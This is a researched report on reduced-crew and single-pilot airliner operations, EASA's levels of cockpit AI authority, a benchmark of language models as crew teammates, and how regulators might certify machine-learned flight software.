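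In aviation, whoever proposes a change must show that it is safe. A finding that eMCO's safety has not been demonstrated is therefore enough to refuse permission, but it doesn't rule out eMCO for good or mean that the evidence is evenly balanced. The lack of a cross-check and the grogginess of a pilot just woken from rest result from the design of eMCO, so better statistics alone won't remove them. Manufacturers need either equipment that does the work of an alert second pilot or proof that flights are safe without one.

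### Flying the whole way alone

Single-pilot operations (SiPO) are harder to justify because there is no resting pilot to call back. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck examine several versions. They think flying today's airliners with one pilot and no other changes would not be safe enough. A trained flight attendant or other employee could act as a backup, but would need regular practice and a place on every flight, which would reduce the savings. A pilot on the ground could help throughout the flight, but the airline would still be paying for two pilots, who would find it harder to talk to each other.

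The remaining options are more automation or a ground operator who watches several flights and helps when one has a problem. The operator would depend on a secure and reliable data link, and might have to understand an unfamiliar emergency after hours of boredom. Automation would have to detect the pilot's collapse almost instantly during take-off or landing, then either stop the aircraft on the runway or fly it to a suitable airport and land. Garmin's Autoland already does part of this in small aircraft.

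In practice, the researchers say, a SiPO airliner would need to be able to fly itself. The pilot would mainly be useful for making decisions when something unexpected happened. Bainbridge thought people did a similar job badly. An aircraft that could land safely without its pilot would solve the incapacitation problem, but the pilot would still have nobody to check a bad decision.

### Where the industry and regulators stand

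Airbus has presented eMCO as an ambition for long-haul flights and has tested some of the technology that might support it. Its DragonFly project, announced in 2023, used an A350-1000 to test automatic emergency diversions, automatic landings and assistance for pilots while taxiing. Such systems could make two-pilot flights safer even if regulators never allow eMCO.

The pilots' associations want two pilots on duty in the cockpit throughout the flight. ALPA, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) formed a coalition against reduced crews in 2023. They have an interest in protecting jobs as well as passengers, and they opposed the earlier move from three crew members to two, which turned out better than they had feared. An independent study supports their main technical objections to reduced crews, but not the broader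 claim that no future cockpit could resolve them.

EASA started preparing rules for eMCO before the study was complete, and its officials mentioned 2027 as a possible date. The agency has since turned to what it calls the "smart cockpit". It plans to find out whether more advanced assistance makes flights with two pilots safer before considering whether it could make up for the absence of one pilot. That order is sensible, because pilots and regulators could learn how often the new systems fail while a second pilot is still there to notice.

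The subject remains sensitive. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) describes how the project's researchers consulted manufacturers, airlines, regulators and pilots' associations, including Airbus, ECA and IFALPA. But EASA decided that the project should not take part in public conferences, and the planned public closing event became a restricted online meeting with 28 participants.

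In the United States, the FAA joined the European consultation but has not proposed eMCO rules of its own. A 2018 bill in the House of Representatives would have funded research into cargo aircraft with one pilot, but Congress dropped the provision after ALPA campaigned against it. In September 2026, the FAA decided to withdraw the single-pilot exemptions for some Cessna jets. These jets are much smaller than airliners, but the decision gives little reason to expect the agency to approve solo flying in larger aircraft soon.

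Any change would also have to deal with ICAO's standards for international airline flights. They allow one pilot at night or on instruments only in propeller aircraft with a maximum weight of 5,700 kilograms and no more than nine passenger seats. En route, pilots required for cockpit duty may leave their stations only for work connected with the flight or for physiological needs. In 2022 more than 40 countries asked ICAO to help find a safe way to operate airliners with fewer pilots. A long-haul flight may cross a dozen countries, and those countries don't have to accept an aircraft that falls below the international standard. Even if EASA approved eMCO, an airline might be unable to use it on the routes where it would save the most.

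## How much authority a cockpit AI could have

If an airliner flew with one pilot at the controls, equipment would have to do part of the second pilot's job, and some developers want to use machine-learned systems for this. Such a system might only highlight a storm on a map, or it might choose an airport and fly the aircraft there. EASA grades these possibilities in a concept paper, which sets out its thinking before it writes binding rules. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024 and a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026.

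### EASA's six levels

EASA started from a model that Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 2000 when it defined its levels of AI. The model divides a task into four steps: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. An AI system's level depends on which steps it supports or takes over, and on what its user, normally the pilot in a cockpit, can still stop.

| Level | Who selects the decision | Who carries it out | What the pilot can override | EASA's term for the pilot's authority |
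|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | The pilot, using information the AI has gathered or analysed | The pilot | Everything | Full |
| 1B: human assistance | The pilot, with options suggested by the AI | The pilot | Everything | Full |
| 2A: cooperation | The pilot, or the AI under the pilot's direction | The AI | Every decision and every action | Full |
| 2B: collaboration | The pilot and the AI, which makes some decisions without approval | Both, and they can swap tasks | Every action | Partial |
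| 3A: safeguarded automation | The AI | The AI | Selected decisions and actions, after an alert, when safety requires it | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | The AI | The AI | Nothing | Not applicable |

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. At Level 2A, designers fix in advance which tasks the AI does. At Level 2B, the AI and the pilot can hand tasks back and forth during the flight. In one of EASA's examples, the AI manages speed during a descent while the pilot manages attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone.

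A system's level reflects the most it can do and stays the same throughout a flight. An assistant that mostly answers questions but can also fly a descent has the level of the descent function, even on flights when nobody uses it. EASA also leaves conventional automation out of the classification. If an AI recommends an airport, the pilot accepts the recommendation and an ordinary autopilot flies the plane there, the AI is at Level 1B. Garmin's Autoland, which is conventional, has no AI level. So the level is a poor guide to how much of a flight is controlled by computers. It also doesn't measure how dangerous a failure would be, which EASA grades separately.

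The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 isn't entirely clear. EASA states in Issue 02 that the pilot carries out all actions at Level 1, but a later note allows some Level 1 systems to act automatically. The same document assigns Level 2A to an AI that configures the aircraft for an approach after the pilot has made the decision. Applicants in doubt should assume the higher level.

Issue 02 gave detailed guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. According to EASA's announcement (EASA, 2026), the proposed Issue 03 adds Level 3, where the person overseeing the system may be somewhere else or absent. It also covers two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, which is not in Issue 02, for AI that gathers and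 analyses information without dealing directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, reports that the proposal keeps the six existing sublevels. It describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3: remote oversight, in which a person steps in when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate system does the monitoring. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA may still change the text.

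### A sick passenger over the Atlantic

Suppose an airliner with two pilots is halfway from London to New York when a passenger develops severe chest pain. A doctor on board wants the passenger in hospital as soon as possible. The crew can divert to one of three airports. Keflavik in Iceland is 90 minutes away, but has a crosswind gusting to 35 knots, close to the aircraft's limit. Shannon in Ireland is 100 minutes away and has good weather. Gander in Canada also has good weather and is much closer to New York, but is 130 minutes away.

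At Level 1A, the AI collects the weather reports, airport notices and flying times and puts them on a map. It might also predict that the wind at Keflavik will strengthen. The pilots compare the airports and choose one. An aid like this could have helped the pilot in EASA's simulator study who headed for Lisbon because he had missed that the airport was closed.

At Level 1B, the AI ranks the airports, puts Shannon first and gives its reasons. The captain decides. One pilot then asks the controller for a new clearance and enters the route, and the autopilot turns the aircraft. If the crew ignores the recommendation, the aircraft carries on towards New York.

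Level 2A covers two different arrangements. In one, the captain chooses Shannon and the AI loads the route, turns the aircraft and plans the descent. In the other, the AI chooses Shannon and starts the turn, but the captain can reject the choice or stop the turn at any time. EASA describes the pilot as having full authority in both.

At Level 2B, the captain and the AI divide the work. While the captain talks to the doctor, the AI picks Shannon, arranges the new route with the controller and begins the turn. It then tells the captain what it has done and why. The captain can stop the turn or ask the AI to reconsider Keflavik, but may not hear about the decision until the aircraft is already turning.

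At Level 3A, the AI chooses the airport and flies there without anyone reviewing the choice. If, for example, Shannon closes, an alert goes to a supervisor, who may be on the ground and can then override the plan. At Level 3B, the AI chooses the airport, flies there and lands with no supervisor, and nobody can change its decision.

The pilot stops deciding and starts supervising partway through Level 2A, when the system's choice takes effect if the pilot does nothing. At 1B, the aircraft keeps flying towards New York until someone chooses an airport. In the second version of 2A, it turns towards Shannon unless the pilot objects. The pilot has the same formal authority in both cases, but in the second has to notice a bad choice in time to stop it, which people who supervise reliable automation often fail to do.

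A late objection can delay the patient's treatment. If the aircraft flies towards Shannon for ten minutes before the captain decides on Gander, it needs about ten more to get back to where it turned. The patient reaches Gander about 20 minutes later than if the captain had chosen it at once.

Even so, a diversion gives the captain far more time than some other decisions at the same level. One of EASA's examples of Level 2A is a system that decides whether to land or go around when the aircraft reaches the height at which it must do one or the other. The pilot can overrule it, but has only seconds to do so. Two systems can both be at Level 2A and give the pilot "full" authority, even though the override is nearly useless in one of them.

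### How advice can settle a decision

Software can make much of the decision even at Level 1B. For example, a simple program might rank airports by flying time and add a penalty for each knot of crosswind above 15. Keflavik's crosswind is 20 knots above that threshold.

| Penalty for each knot above 15 | Keflavik's score, in minutes | Shannon's score, in minutes | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
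| 15 seconds | 95 | 100 | Keflavik |
| 30 seconds | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 60 seconds | 110 | 100 | Shannon |

The captain sees a list of airports, ranked by how an engineer, perhaps years earlier, chose to weigh flying time against wind speed. In a machine-learned system, nobody may have chosen that weighting. Training might have produced it from records of past diversions, in which crews could have avoided Keflavik for reasons that don't apply to this flight.

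The software can also leave out an airport. EASA says a 1B system may present only some of the possible options. If Gander is missing from the list, the captain can still choose it, but has to think of it without help.

The clearest evidence of this influence predates today's AI. In 1997 Philip Smith, Elaine McCoy and Charles Layton reported on 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots who had tried three versions of a flight-planning tool. An early recommendation from the computer affected how people understood the situation and judged the alternatives. Giving a person the final say is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the advice may already have changed what that person thinks the problem is. EASA now says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

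In a 2024 study that comes close to the Atlantic example, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues had 32 professional pilots make diversion decisions with different kinds of AI support. One recommended an airport, while the other supported the pilots continuously as they worked towards a decision. Continuous support helped pilots reason forward from the situation and think about matters the software didn't cover. They decided faster when they had recommendations as well as continuous support. The pilots' comments suggested that designers should concentrate on helping crews gather information quickly.

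Faster decisions aren't always better, and a study of 32 pilots can't measure how often bad advice would lead to a dangerous choice. The pilots also knew they were testing a new tool, so they may have checked its output more carefully than they would after a thousand uneventful flights with it.

An AI's advice could still help crews even if they miss most of its errors. Suppose crews working alone choose a poor airport in five diversions out of 100. With the AI, they follow its good advice, but it gives bad advice in three diversions out of 100 and they reject only one of those recommendations. They now choose a poor airport twice instead of five times. Whether a real aid would do as well depends on how often it is wrong and whether crews would have avoided its errors on their own.

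Crews could guard against errors in the ranking by agreeing on an airport before looking at it. That would take time and lose some of the ranking's benefit. But if both pilots read the recommendation first, they share any error in it, and cross-checking is poor at catching shared errors.

### Systems on paper, in tests and in service

The table gives some examples of cockpit AI. EASA links its radio and virtual co-pilot examples to Levels 1B and 2B. The other levels are estimates based on what each system does.

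| System | What it does | Level | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency aid | Suggests a frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes | 1B | Example in EASA's guidance |
| PilotEye, by Daedalean | Uses cameras to look for hazards such as other aircraft | 1A | Tested on small aircraft |
| FOR-DEC AI, by Kairós Aeroespacial | Compares options and points out uncertainty | 1B | Shown in September 2026 |
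| ATTOL, by Airbus | Uses cameras to taxi, take off and land | 2A | Tested on an A350, 2018–2020 |
| Merlin Pilot, by Merlin | Assists a human pilot at first, with autonomous flight planned later | 2A or higher | Tested on small aircraft |
| Proxima, by EASA | Works with a pilot as a virtual co-pilot | 2B | Example in EASA's guidance |

FOR-DEC AI is the closest of these to the diversion example. It is named after a method that many European airlines teach: establish the facts, list the options, weigh the risks and benefits, decide, execute and check. EASA picked it as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition at its AI Days in Cologne, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Conference attendees voted for the winners, so reaching the final is little evidence that the system is safe.

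Kairós says that "The pilot remains the decision-maker" and that the crew can trace the software's reasoning. The first claim is correct in the formal sense used for Level 1B, but the flight-planning experiment suggests it doesn't show how much the software influences the pilot's decisions. Traceable reasoning could help a pilot spot a bad recommendation if the pilot has time to read it and it accurately reflects how the software reached its answer.

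EASA's example of Level 2B is Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with a reduced crew. Proxima would share goals and tasks with the pilot and discuss changes of plan in ordinary language. The agency calls it a "virtual use case" and uses it to try out the guidance.

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction*, propose a similar arrangement for single-pilot airliners, with a ground station as a third partner. The pilot, the AI and the ground station would share information and responsibility and shift tasks between them, while the pilot kept final control. The paper sets out design principles but reports no flight or simulator tests of them. The principles may also be hard to satisfy all at once, because an AI that takes over tasks is most useful when the pilot is overloaded, which is also when the pilot is least able to check it.

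Airbus has flown camera-based automation on a large airliner. In December 2019 an A350-1000 made eight automatic take-offs at Toulouse, using image recognition instead of a radio beam to stay on the runway centreline. By the end of the ATTOL project in mid-2020, Airbus had made more than 500 test flights. It used about 450 of them only to collect video for developing the software, and six, each with five take-offs and landings, to test the autonomous functions.

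Those flights showed that the technique could work on a full-sized airliner, but not that it was reliable enough for passengers. Even after 30 perfect landings in a row, the true failure rate could be nearly 10%. Test pilots were also on board to take over. The technique might eventually allow automatic landings at airports that lack the radio beams these landings now require. Airbus has continued the work with its DragonFly tests and with Optimate, a project that has used an electric truck to develop automated taxiing.

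Many more developers work on small aircraft. Siff (2026) counted more than a dozen companies working on AI-related products for cockpits in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*. One of the three he covers, PlaneDNA, analyses maintenance records, which shows how loosely the industry uses the term. In cargo flying, Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engined turboprop, with nobody on board in late 2023 while a pilot supervised from the ground. That flight is better evidence about remote operation than about AI, because conventional software can also fly an aircraft without a pilot on board.

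No machine-learned system is publicly known to hold flight authority on any large airliner in service. EASA wrote in September 2026 that the industry was exploring AI to assist aircrew, and expected more advanced automation in the longer term. It has also said that it already applies its concept papers to certification projects, though this does not mean it has approved any system. In October 2024 the manager of its AI programme said its framework would allow it in 2025 to certify a first Level 1 system, which would only assist a person (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). For now, the automation that can steer an airliner or limit what its pilots do, such as automatic landing and Airbus's hard limits, is conventional.

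### Language models as crew members

A virtual co-pilot that talks would probably use a large language model, the type of software behind chatbots. It would need to know about flying, but a good first officer must also speak up, share information and notice what the captain has missed. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on such teamwork skills using 240 tasks, 23 of them based on accident and incident reports from aviation and the chemical industry. The rest came from sources such as medical cases, programming problems and negotiations.

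In each task, the model exchanges three to eight rounds of messages with a small team. One teammate follows a script and causes a problem, and other language models play the rest. Wu and colleagues ran every task in three versions: the model alone with all the facts, the model in a team where nothing went wrong, and the model in a team with the problem. They scored a model only on tasks it could solve alone, so that a low score would reflect poor teamwork and not a lack of knowledge. They ran the version with the problem three times and used code to check the results.

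One set of tasks resembles the situation on United Airlines flight 173, whose captain focused on the landing gear while the fuel ran out. In these tasks, a senior teammate becomes absorbed in a minor problem as a deadline approaches, and the model has to bring the team back to its main goal in time. The table shows the range of scores for the five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on this skill and five others. The cockpit examples are analogies, and most of the tasks were set elsewhere.

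| Skill | A similar problem in a cockpit | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting unsafe pressure | The captain wants to continue an unsafe approach | 93–98% |
| Seeking information | A colleague has read about an airport closure but doesn't mention it | 74–94% |
| Keeping the team on track | A minor fault distracts the captain from the fuel | 67–94% |
| Checking inherited work | An earlier system has left a false entry | 64–98% |
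| Taking the initiative | Nobody is watching the altitude | 54–87% |
| Responding to a colleague who withdraws | A pilot goes quiet after an argument | 37–56% |

Some of these results are encouraging. The best models rarely gave way to unsafe pressure, whereas first officers have sometimes given way to a captain who was making a dangerous mistake. But the same models often missed problems that nobody pointed out. In an earlier round of tests, three of the leading commercial models took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet working day and in 72% on a busy one. A cockpit emergency is also busy, so a virtual co-pilot might miss the most problems when the pilot most needs help noticing them.

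Across all 18 models, 45% of failures came after the model had recognised the problem, and for the flagship models the figure was 62%. Some models objected and then gave in, while others described the problem without solving it. The crew of flight 173 had failed in much the same way. Giving the models more time to reason raised the overall scores of five of the six models tested by only 2.7 to 5.7 points, and lowered the sixth model's score.

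The highest overall score was 82.2 out of 100, but this doesn't mean that a model would do 82% of a co-pilot's job. The score combines aviation with medicine, programming and bargaining, and it excludes any tasks that the model being scored could not solve alone. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, solved 186 of the 240 tasks alone, so the other 54 don't count towards its score. This exclusion matters in flight, where an error caused by ignorance is as dangerous as one caused by poor teamwork.

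The tasks also differ from flight in ways that probably make them easier. The conversation pauses until the model replies, whereas an aircraft keeps moving. The model doesn't have to follow instruments, alarms and a noisy radio at the same time. Accident reports are public, so a model may have seen the original case in its training data. Wu and colleagues kept 80 tasks private, and models scored about the same on those as on the public ones. This suggests developers had not tuned their models to the published tasks, but the private tasks came from the same kinds of sources, so models may have seen those cases in training too.

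The results can't be converted into an accident rate either. A model that fails 3% of the tests would be alarming if every flight posed such a problem, but few flights do, and a human colleague might catch the error. But 30 tasks for each skill are too few to reveal rare failures.

The tests' largest gap is that no pilot took part, so they can't show whether a captain would act on a language model's warning, stop checking its work after months of good advice, or waste time arguing with it in an emergency. To find out, researchers would have to put airline pilots in a simulator with a virtual co-pilot, have it give wrong advice when they don't expect it, and compare their performance with that of ordinary two-pilot crews facing the same failures.

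## What regulators require before AI may be used in a cockpit

Before a virtual co-pilot or a runway-finding camera can be used on an airliner, a regulator has to approve its software. Regulators already have a method for this, but it relies on people having written the software to meet requirements that other people can read.

### How regulators approve conventional software

Engineers first list the ways a function could fail and how serious each failure would be. An automatic landing system that stops working in the cruise has little effect, but if it steers the aircraft off the runway without warning, everyone on board could die. The severity determines how rare the failure must be and the assurance level, which is how rigorously the company must develop the software.

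| Severity | Typical effect | Must be rarer than | Assurance level | Objectives for the software developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion flight hours | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
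| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can prove the strictest target by test flying. For hardware, engineers can estimate the risk by combining known failure rates. If two independent power supplies each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But software fails when conditions expose a design mistake, rather than from wear, and two computers running the same program will fail together in the same conditions. Nobody can reliably calculate how often that will happen, so regulators accept a disciplined development process instead of a probability.

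The standard for that process is DO-178C, which American and European regulators both recognise. Developers break each requirement into more detailed ones and write code to meet them. They must be able to trace every requirement to code and all the code back to requirements. They also base their tests on the requirements, then measure how much of the program those tests exercised.

The lock that kept the Lufthansa A320's reverse thrust unavailable at Warsaw shows how the testing requirements differ by level. In simplified form, the software releases reverse thrust if both the left and right landing gear carry enough weight. At Level C, the tests must run that instruction at least once. At Level B, they must also produce both outcomes, locked and released. At Level A, they must show that each leg can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: both legs loaded, only the left, and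 only the right.

The Warsaw lock would have passed all these tests, because the software did what its requirement specified. Tracing code to requirements can't show whether the requirements were right. Engineers can also choose the wrong assurance level. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as only "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and stop it.

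### Where the method fails for a neural network

Suppose a company trains a neural network to find the runway in pictures from a camera on the aircraft, so that the autopilot can land without radio beams. Engineers can easily write the first requirement, that the network must find the runway from three miles away and locate it to within a few metres. The method fails at the next step, which is to break that requirement into detailed ones that lead to code. Nobody wrote the rules that the network follows, and engineers can't trace its numbers, perhaps millions of them, to individual requirements.

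*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, identifies the same gap. Measuring test coverage doesn't fill it. Each picture typically goes through the same multiplications and additions, so one test picture may run nearly all of the code, and a network that mistakes motorways for runways could still have perfect coverage.

Developers often rely on testing a neural network with pictures that weren't used to train it, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). But under DO-178C, testing is only part of the evidence, because it can't show that there are no errors.

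If the network handles 10,000 independent test pictures without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. The last minute of an approach contains 600 pictures at ten a second, so at that rate the network could misread at least one picture in roughly one approach in six. Designers can filter out a single mistake, but successive pictures look alike, so mistakes are likely to come in runs. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) points out that an error in finding the runway can spread to the estimate of the aircraft's position and to its guidance.

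### What EASA would accept instead

EASA's 2024 concept paper proposes "learning assurance", which would require developers to show that they controlled the data and the training, and that the result works under stated conditions. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that EASA's W-shaped process adds stages for training the network and verifying what it has learned. Developers still have to test the finished software on the aircraft's own computer because, for example, rounding the network's numbers to fit a smaller chip could change its answers.

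The company first defines the conditions of use. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example for runway detection. It sets ranges for six parameters, which together describe a cone-shaped region of normal approaches. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, no other runway may fit the same approach, and the landing must take place in clear weather and daylight. These conditions exclude fog, when an automatic landing is most useful. They also omit some details that could matter, such as the height of the sun. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German research centre DLR and elsewhere, criticises EASA for requiring developers to define these conditions without telling them how, and proposes a method.

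The data must then represent those conditions. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the conditions into small boxes and checking each one. Splitting each of the six parameters into ten ranges gives a million boxes. Adding the sun's height, haze and runway wetness, each also split into ten ranges, gives a billion. Developers can merge boxes in which the network should behave similarly, but they must justify each merger.

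The test pictures must also be independent of the training pictures. If both sets include Heathrow's runways, the network may do well by memorizing them. The runtime-monitoring paper assigns all pictures of any one runway to the same set. This keeps memorization from inflating the results, but it makes the test effectively smaller. 10,000 pictures of 100 runways are closer to 100 tests than to 10,000 when the question is, for example, whether the network works at a new airport. Even with no failures on those 100 runways, it might still fail at up to 3% of new ones.

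Outsiders can seldom check such claims. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a set of runway images for research, notes that earlier landing studies typically used private data or a single simulator and rarely described their conditions of use in detail.

During learning assurance, developers have to estimate how much worse the network will perform on new pictures than on the ones they used. EASA calls this generalisation. The estimate holds only if the new pictures come from the same mix of conditions as the test set. If an airline starts flying to snowy airports that the test set left out, the estimate no longer applies, however many pictures it was based on.

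Robustness testing checks whether small changes, such as glare, a dirty lens or worn paint, can cause large errors. For some small networks, software can prove whether such errors can occur for any input within a range. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that a program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One property was, roughly, that the network would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

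Those networks had five inputs, whereas one that reads camera pictures may have a million. Researchers can still prove that limited changes to a given picture won't shift the runway's detected position too far. But they can't prove that the network recognises every runway, because nobody can define mathematically which pictures show one.

EASA also wants the system to be explainable. Engineers and accident investigators would get a detailed account of how the network works, while pilots would get only what they need, in time to use it. With the runway system, pilots might see a box around the detected runway on a display, with an indication of how uncertain its position is.

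A method called conformal prediction can provide the uncertainty. Developers take, say, 1,000 new pictures and measure how much they would have to enlarge each predicted box to cover the real runway. They sort these margins from smallest to largest and add the 901st to every future box, which should then cover the runway at least 90% of the time. This 90% is an average across all the pictures, so coverage could be much lower at an unusual airport. The guarantee also fails if the pictures in service differ from the sample.

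Once the system is in service, the airline or manufacturer has to record and monitor its performance. Counting serious failures would be a slow way to detect a decline. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 landings, a fleet making 1,000 landings a day will have one about every 100 days, and it could take more than a year to notice that the rate had doubled. At airports with radio beams, comparing the network's position estimate with the beams on every landing would reveal a gradual decline much sooner.

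The network would not be allowed to learn from these landings by itself. EASA's current proposal doesn't permit learning during operations, the agency told Halldale for *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry. Developers would have to retrain the network on the ground and put the new version through a controlled approval process.

### The limit at Level C

EASA doesn't yet trust learning assurance enough to rely on it where failure would be most dangerous. Its 2024 concept paper said the agency would initially accept supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, only if no machine-learned component needed Level A or B. It would accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at Level D. Designers can sometimes develop a conventional component to a lower level because an independent one backs it up, but the paper doesn't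 allow this for components of the machine-learned part.

The limit still appears to apply in late 2026. EASA told Halldale that its November 2025 proposal also initially restricts how critical an AI system can be, though Halldale's article doesn't list the levels. The draft industry standard described in the SAE and EUROCAE presentation also stops at Level C.

The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's proposed Issue 03 would let a system that makes flying safer overall qualify at one level lower than normal, such as Level C instead of Level B, except where a failure could be catastrophic. The post is unsigned, so it is a weak source for this, and EASA could still drop the idea.

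Whether the limit rules out a network depends on what the network is used for. A display that outlines the runway on a clear day might need only Level C or D, because the pilots can look out of the window. If the same network steered the aircraft to touchdown in fog, an undetected error could be catastrophic, so the network would need Level A and EASA would not accept it. The limit also makes solo flying harder to approve, because if the pilot collapses, nobody on board can correct the machine that takes over.

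### Can regulators test the human role?

EASA asks for a "clear and workable human role" for pilots, covering training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. Regulators can test part of each of these but mostly have to assume the rest.

Engineers can test alerts fairly easily by feeding the runway system bad pictures and counting how often it warns the crew. But suppose the system is wrong on one approach in 1,000, and its monitor catches 95% of those errors and gives a false alarm on 1% of good approaches. Over 100,000 approaches, crews would get 95 correct warnings and about 1,000 false ones. The monitor would meet a target of catching 95% of errors, but pilots would learn that most of its alerts were false.

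Explanations are harder to test. Researchers can give the same bad advice to two groups of crews, one with an explanation and one without, and see which group rejects it more often. That shows whether the explanation is useful, but not whether it reflects how the network reached its answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* describes an attempt to examine what a runway network computes internally, but states that a full account of a deep network is out of reach. An explanation could therefore sound right for years and then mislead a crew.

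Design rules already require that each pilot be able to disconnect the autopilot quickly, and inspectors can easily check that the button works. Whether a pilot notices soon enough that they need to override the automation depends on the situation, as the MCAS accidents showed.

The crew then has to recover, which means getting the aircraft back to a safe state. If the runway network fails at 200 feet in poor visibility, the crew has to go around. Regulators can test this in a simulator by making the network fail when crews don't expect it. But to show with 95% confidence that crews fail less than once in 100 attempts, researchers would need about 300 successes in a row. Recruiting enough crews could be slow, since DLR took ten months to find five for one of its eMCO experiments.

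Manufacturers in Europe already have to propose the minimum pilot training for a new airliner, and EASA has to approve it. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a 2025 presentation by Waller, an agency official, lists further objectives for AI, including adapting training to it and assessing whether it will make people lose skills. An examiner can check that a pilot knows the system's conditions of use, rejects a bad output and can fly without the system.

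Loss of skill takes years to appear, and researchers can't measure it without earlier tests of the same pilots. Regulators could require airlines to run these tests before introducing an AI system and at intervals afterwards.

Training schools may have time to prepare for the higher levels. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and suggested that schools focus on Level 1 for now.

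### What is binding so far

Most of what EASA has written about AI is not yet law. The table shows the position in early October 2026.

| Text | Status | Effect on cockpit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existing design and operating rules | Binding | Apply whether or not the software learned from data |
| Special conditions for a certification project | Binding on that applicant | Let a regulator add requirements for new technology |
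| Article 108 of the EU AI Act | Binding on the European Commission | Requires future aviation rules to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed | Would set general specifications for Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's second AI proposal | Planned | Would connect those specifications to aviation's existing rules |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Shows applicants what evidence EASA expects at Levels 1 and 2 |
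| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Proposed guidance | Would add Level 3 and more types of AI |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard | Draft | Would give developers a shared process up to Level C |
| FAA AI roadmap | Guidance | Sets out principles and plans |

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It includes requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight in "high-risk" systems. These apply to airliner cockpits only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. This keeps approval with aviation specialists, but the requirements have little practical effect on cockpits until those rules exist.

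EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Ryan, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. The proposal's detailed specifications would bind airlines and manufacturers only if binding rules referred to them.

The second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026, is meant to make that connection. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules that the agency intends to amend, including those for aircraft design, air operations and pilot licensing. The second proposal will therefore matter more to airlines and pilots than the first.

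EASA can consider an application before these rules are in place. According to its AI roadmap, it applies its concept papers through special conditions, which regulators write when existing rules don't cover a new feature. An applicant who agrees to these conditions must meet them, although the concept papers are only guidance for everyone else.

### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA can also use special conditions, but it has relied more on existing rules and has not publicly proposed anything comparable to NPA 2025-07. Its main policy document, a 2024 roadmap, commits the agency to moving in small steps, starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, whose behaviour is fixed before approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and needs continuing assurance.

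The roadmap also warns against describing AI as a person, partly because this can obscure who is responsible for it, while EASA writes about "human-AI teaming". The difference in language may matter less than it seems, since both agencies are starting with systems that do not keep learning in service and want evidence in proportion to the risk. But EASA has published far more detail about what an applicant would have to show.

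Both agencies hope to use the standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The two bodies formed a joint committee in 2019, which published a list of concerns in 2021 and then began drafting a process for networks that learn from labelled data and do not change in service. SAE members submitted about 1,800 comments in the first ballot on the draft, which ended in April 2025.

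The committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 but missed that date. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that EUROCAE still listed it as a draft on 2 October, with a target of 31 December. A second edition is supposed to add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

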